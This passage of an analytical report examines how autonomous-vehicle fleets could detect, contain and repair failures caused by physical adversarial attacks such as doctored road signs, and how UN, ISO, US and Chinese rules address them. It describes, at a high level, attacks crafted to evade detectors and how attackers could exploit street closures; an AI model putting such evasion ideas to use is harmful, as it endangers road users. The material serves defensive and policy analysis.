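The perfect score may overstate how well the detector would work in practice. It raised no false alarms, but with only 1,780 normal samples, the true rate could still be up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds. The detector had also trained on the same three attacks, though on a different route. Two methods trained only on normal images caught the blur but missed every ghost object, which suggests that an unfamiliar attack would be much harder to detect.

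A printed pattern probably poses a more basic problem for AD². A sticker on a van looks the same to neighbouring cameras and stays put from one frame to the next, so there may be no inconsistency to detect. Sahu and colleagues didn't test printed patterns. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, arguing that evading it would require very precise sound or radio signals. That is plausible for the attacks they studied, but it doesn't apply to a sticker. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors by designing attacks against each one.

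*That Person Moves Like a Car* (Man et al., 2023) describes a check that compares an object's label with its movement over time. If the software reports a pedestrian but the object's track resembles a car's, the label is suspect. The method caught about 99% of attacks adapted to evade it, with false alarms about 5% of the time. But it only works on moving objects that the software has already detected, so it can't find a hidden van or correct a misread sign.

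A monitor can also compare the outputs of different perception modules. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes monitors that run consistency checks on these outputs. One version looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed checks. In simulated drives with Baidu's Apollo software, the monitors typically took under five milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough warning to stop before an accident.

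Looking for the explanation with the fewest faulty modules makes sense for accidental faults, which rarely affect several modules at once. In an attack, this method could identify the wrong module as faulty. If one object fools both the camera and lidar detectors and only the radar detects it, the method would identify the radar as faulty.

Most research on these defences still comes from general computer vision. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, includes 115 works on defences, only 33 of them specifically about autonomous systems.

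### Counting failures until someone stops them

Suppose a doctored sign causes r failures a day. If the operator takes a time T₁ to detect the problem and a further T₂ to contain it, then:

expected failures = r × (T₁ + T₂)

Defences in the car reduce the failure rate, r. Everything the operator does afterwards reduces T₁ or T₂, and halving the total time prevents as many failures as halving r. At the earlier example's rate of ten failures a day, the expected number of failures is about 0.4 if the operator contains the problem in an hour and 320 if it takes 32 days.

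The formula describes serial failures, where one object makes cars fail one after another. In a simultaneous failure, most of the cars may have stopped before anyone can react, so a quick response mainly shortens the disruption. Monitoring that relies on detecting failures also can't prevent the first one, which matters a great deal if it is a collision.

### Comparing reports from different cars

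An operator could have each car report unusual events, such as sudden braking or a sign that doesn't match the map, and count them by location. If several cars brake hard at the same junction, there may be a shared cause, which would be hard to infer from a single car.

It is hard to decide how many unusual events at one junction should trigger an alert. Suppose a fleet watches 10,000 junctions, each with 200 passes a day, and one pass in 1,000 normally produces an unusual event. Each junction then averages 0.2 events a day. An alert set at three events in a day would go off by chance at about 11 junctions daily, while one set at four would give about one false alert every two days. If a sign caused ten failures a day, it would take an average of 7.2 hours to reach three and 9.6 hours to reach four. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why detecting a pattern can take several hours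 even with good data.

Some failures also leave no unusual event to count, as may happen when a car misses a stop sign and crosses an empty junction. But other cars in the fleet probably detected that sign yesterday. If 200 cars found a sign there and the first car today doesn't, the change is worth checking immediately, without waiting for more failures.

However, agreement between cars with the same software is weak evidence. If 50 of them read a doctored sign as an 80 km/h limit, they may all have made the same mistake. An operator should therefore give more weight to a sudden change in what the cars report than to how many of them agree.

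### Closing a street or pausing the service

Once an operator suspects a location, it can route its cars around it. This can take minutes, because only the map or the routing rules need to change. If the operator in the example above noticed the third failure and stopped sending cars through the junction an hour later, the expected total would be about 3.4 failures.

Closing a location works well against a sign on a pole but does nothing against a pattern on a moving van. If an attacker puts up 20 signs, the operator has to find all 20. Closures could even become the attacker's aim. If a cheap poster is enough to make an operator close a junction, a few dozen could keep a fleet out of much of a city centre.

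Pausing the service limits a failure even when the operator can't locate or doesn't understand its cause. The pause can be partial, as when Waymo suspended freeway rides but kept operating on other roads, or complete. Baidu's Apollo Go paused its whole service in Wuhan on 1 April 2026, the day after about 100 of its cars stopped. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news portal, reports that the service was still paused on 9 July. It attributes the cars' stoppage to lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, but gives no source for this. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that by 23 July China was again allowing robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

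A pause of over three months contains a failure very effectively but is very expensive. It also doesn't clear the road, since someone still has to move the cars that have already stopped.

### How long repairs have taken

An over-the-air update can reach every car without a workshop visit, but someone first has to find the fault, write a fix and test it. The table uses dates from Waymo's recalls. None of them involved an attack, but the steps after an attack would be similar.

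| Fault | Start | Every affected car updated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with a towed pickup | First collision, 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 days |
| Passing stopped school buses | Faulty update reaches most cars, mid-September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | About 9 weeks |
| Entering closed construction zones | First incident, 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 days |
| Entering a flooded road | Incident, 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026, interim measures only | Same day |
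| Losing track of a police officer | Collision, 8 May 2026 | Early November 2026 | About 6 months |

Apart from the flood restrictions, these repairs took between one and six months. An operator facing a doctored sign would therefore need to close the junction rather than wait for a repair.

The public may also hear about a problem late. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported the recall on 22 June, five weeks after the last of the spring incidents and a week before every car had the new software.

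The last update does not always end the problem, as the later construction-zone incident showed. Retraining after an attack might stop one pattern but not the next.

### When an update is the new fault

An update can also introduce a new fault across the fleet, as Waymo's school-bus failures showed. An emergency repair after an attack would be particularly risky, because engineers would be under pressure to skip tests.

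Staged release limits the damage by giving new software to a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a fault that causes one failure per 100,000 kilometres, and each car drives 250 kilometres a day. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, the fault would cause ten failures a day. In a trial group of 40, it would cause one every ten days. The operator would have to run the trial for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and longer to be sure that the update caused it. A larger group would find the fault sooner but expose more people to it.

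Releasing an update in stages also delays a good repair. If the old software is failing at a known junction, the operator can keep its cars away from that junction while it rolls out the update slowly. But if the failure occurs in rain across a whole city, the operator has to choose between a slow rollout and a pause in service.

Running different perception models in different cars, known as software diversity, would make it less likely that one pattern fools the whole fleet. It could also make an attack much easier to notice. Suppose the fleet is split evenly between two models, and 200 cars a day pass a doctored sign that fools only one of them. On average, a car running the other model will pass about 14 minutes after the first car, and their readings will differ. In the earlier example, counting failures took 7 to 10 hours to reveal the attack.

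This would work only if the two models rarely disagreed about ordinary signs. Keeping last month's version on half the fleet would be cheaper than developing a second model, but two versions of one model probably share most of their weaknesses, as Sun and colleagues' screen patterns suggested. An old version is more useful as a fallback when an update goes wrong.

### What the rules require

Regulations can bind manufacturers, but industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The table compares nine regulations and standards, and its last column shows what each requires or recommends for cars already on the road.

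| Rule or standard | Binding? | Does it name sensor manipulation? | Evidence from cars in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | Yes, in countries that apply it | Yes, in general terms | Monitoring for attacks on each vehicle type |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | Yes, in countries that apply it | No | Records of which vehicles have which software |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Yes, in countries that apply it, once in force | Not in the session reports | Monitoring and reporting in service |
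| ISO 21448, safety of the intended function | No | No, it excludes cybersecurity threats | Monitoring in operation |
| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | No | Leaves threats to the manufacturer's analysis | Monitoring for new vulnerabilities |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI | No | Concerns errors in AI models generally | Monitoring in operation |
| UL 4600, safety of autonomous products | No | Treats security as part of the safety case | Safety indicators from operation |
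| US recall law | Yes | No | Covers every vehicle with a known defect |
| China's GB 44721-2026, automated driving | Yes, from 1 July 2027 | Not in the official summaries | A safety system covering the product's whole life |

Most of these rules cover more than the individual car in some way, but monitoring a fleet doesn't show in advance how it would fail. A manufacturer could report every incident and still have no estimate of how many cars one sign would fool, or how long the company would take to notice.

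### Where a doctored sign falls between standards

UN Regulation 155 comes closest to describing the problem. The European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess listed threats, including interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect. The regulation's example of manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, which is very different from putting a sticker on a stop sign. Manufacturers must also monitor for attacks, respond within a reasonable time, and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

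UN Regulation 156 covers how updates reach the car. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. That wouldn't help with a fault like the school-bus one, where the update installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. The regulation also doesn't require staged release.

The voluntary standards awkwardly split physical attacks between safety and security. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see in low sun. Antonante and colleagues describe it as mainly concerned with unexpected operating conditions. A sticker exploits this kind of weakness, but ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards. One of these, ISO/SAE 21434, calls for a threat analysis centred on the car's electronics. A careful manufacturer would include doctored signs in that analysis, but one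 that thinks of security as keeping intruders out of the computer might not.

UL 4600 is less prone to this gap because it requires a complete argument that the vehicle is safe, called a safety case, without prescribing any particular technology. Its usefulness against physical attacks depends on how much evidence the assessor demands. For example, an assessor could ask for an attack's success rate against the whole vehicle, measured by testers who know the vehicle's defences.

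### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can adopt a parallel technical regulation.

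Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The parallel regulation also requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

For physical attacks, this approach has advantages over a fixed test with one doctored sign, which would be easy to train for and soon out of date. But a safety case covers only the dangers somebody thought to include, and reports from cars in service will contain little about attacks nobody has tried yet.

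The rules may still change. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework. In November, six governments and the European Union jointly proposed further work, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. The timetable allows until January 2029 for the final round of draft amendments.

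### Recalls in the United States

US law doesn't require approval before a car goes on sale, so regulators rely heavily on recalls. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. The obligation covers every vehicle with the defect, so if the defect is in shared software, the manufacturer must fix every car that runs it.

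It isn't certain that being fooled by an altered sign would count as a defect, but there is a partial precedent. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, without waiting for a criminal attack. A carmaker could argue that a sticker is different because whoever altered the sign is at fault. Tesla said something similar when Tencent's researchers put stickers on a road. That argument is weaker if a human driver would have read the sign correctly.

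Recall law also applies only after a problem has been found. It doesn't require companies to show how quickly they could detect one, and the timelines above suggest that detection may take weeks.

### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 cars, whose driver must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within set conditions. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The car must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Such a driver would rarely mistake a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit sign, so the standard, read strictly, could cover physical attacks without naming them. It is unclear whether inspectors will read it that way.

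The standard also addresses one cause of fleet-wide stoppages. Its final text covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. The draft submitted for approval in June required a car to handle the situation by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails, 凤凰网科技 reported. That would reduce dependence on remote staff and servers, which caused trouble in San Francisco and may have done so in Wuhan. It wouldn't help a car that misreads a sign without detecting the error.

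Other Chinese rules come closer to addressing fleet-wide failure. Separate mandatory standards already cover cybersecurity and software updates. A draft revision of the road traffic law would let authorities suspend the use of a risky automated driving system or order a recall, and would require government departments to organise safety assessments of such systems. In November, a standards committee also published draft guidance on the information security of AI in vehicles.

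Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, are the most specific about response times. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that an operator must send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes and must suspend operations immediately after certain serious crashes or events. Each remote safety officer may normally oversee one car, or up to three with permission. At three cars each, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff for a fleet that size, although answering occasional queries from a car takes less work than overseeing it.
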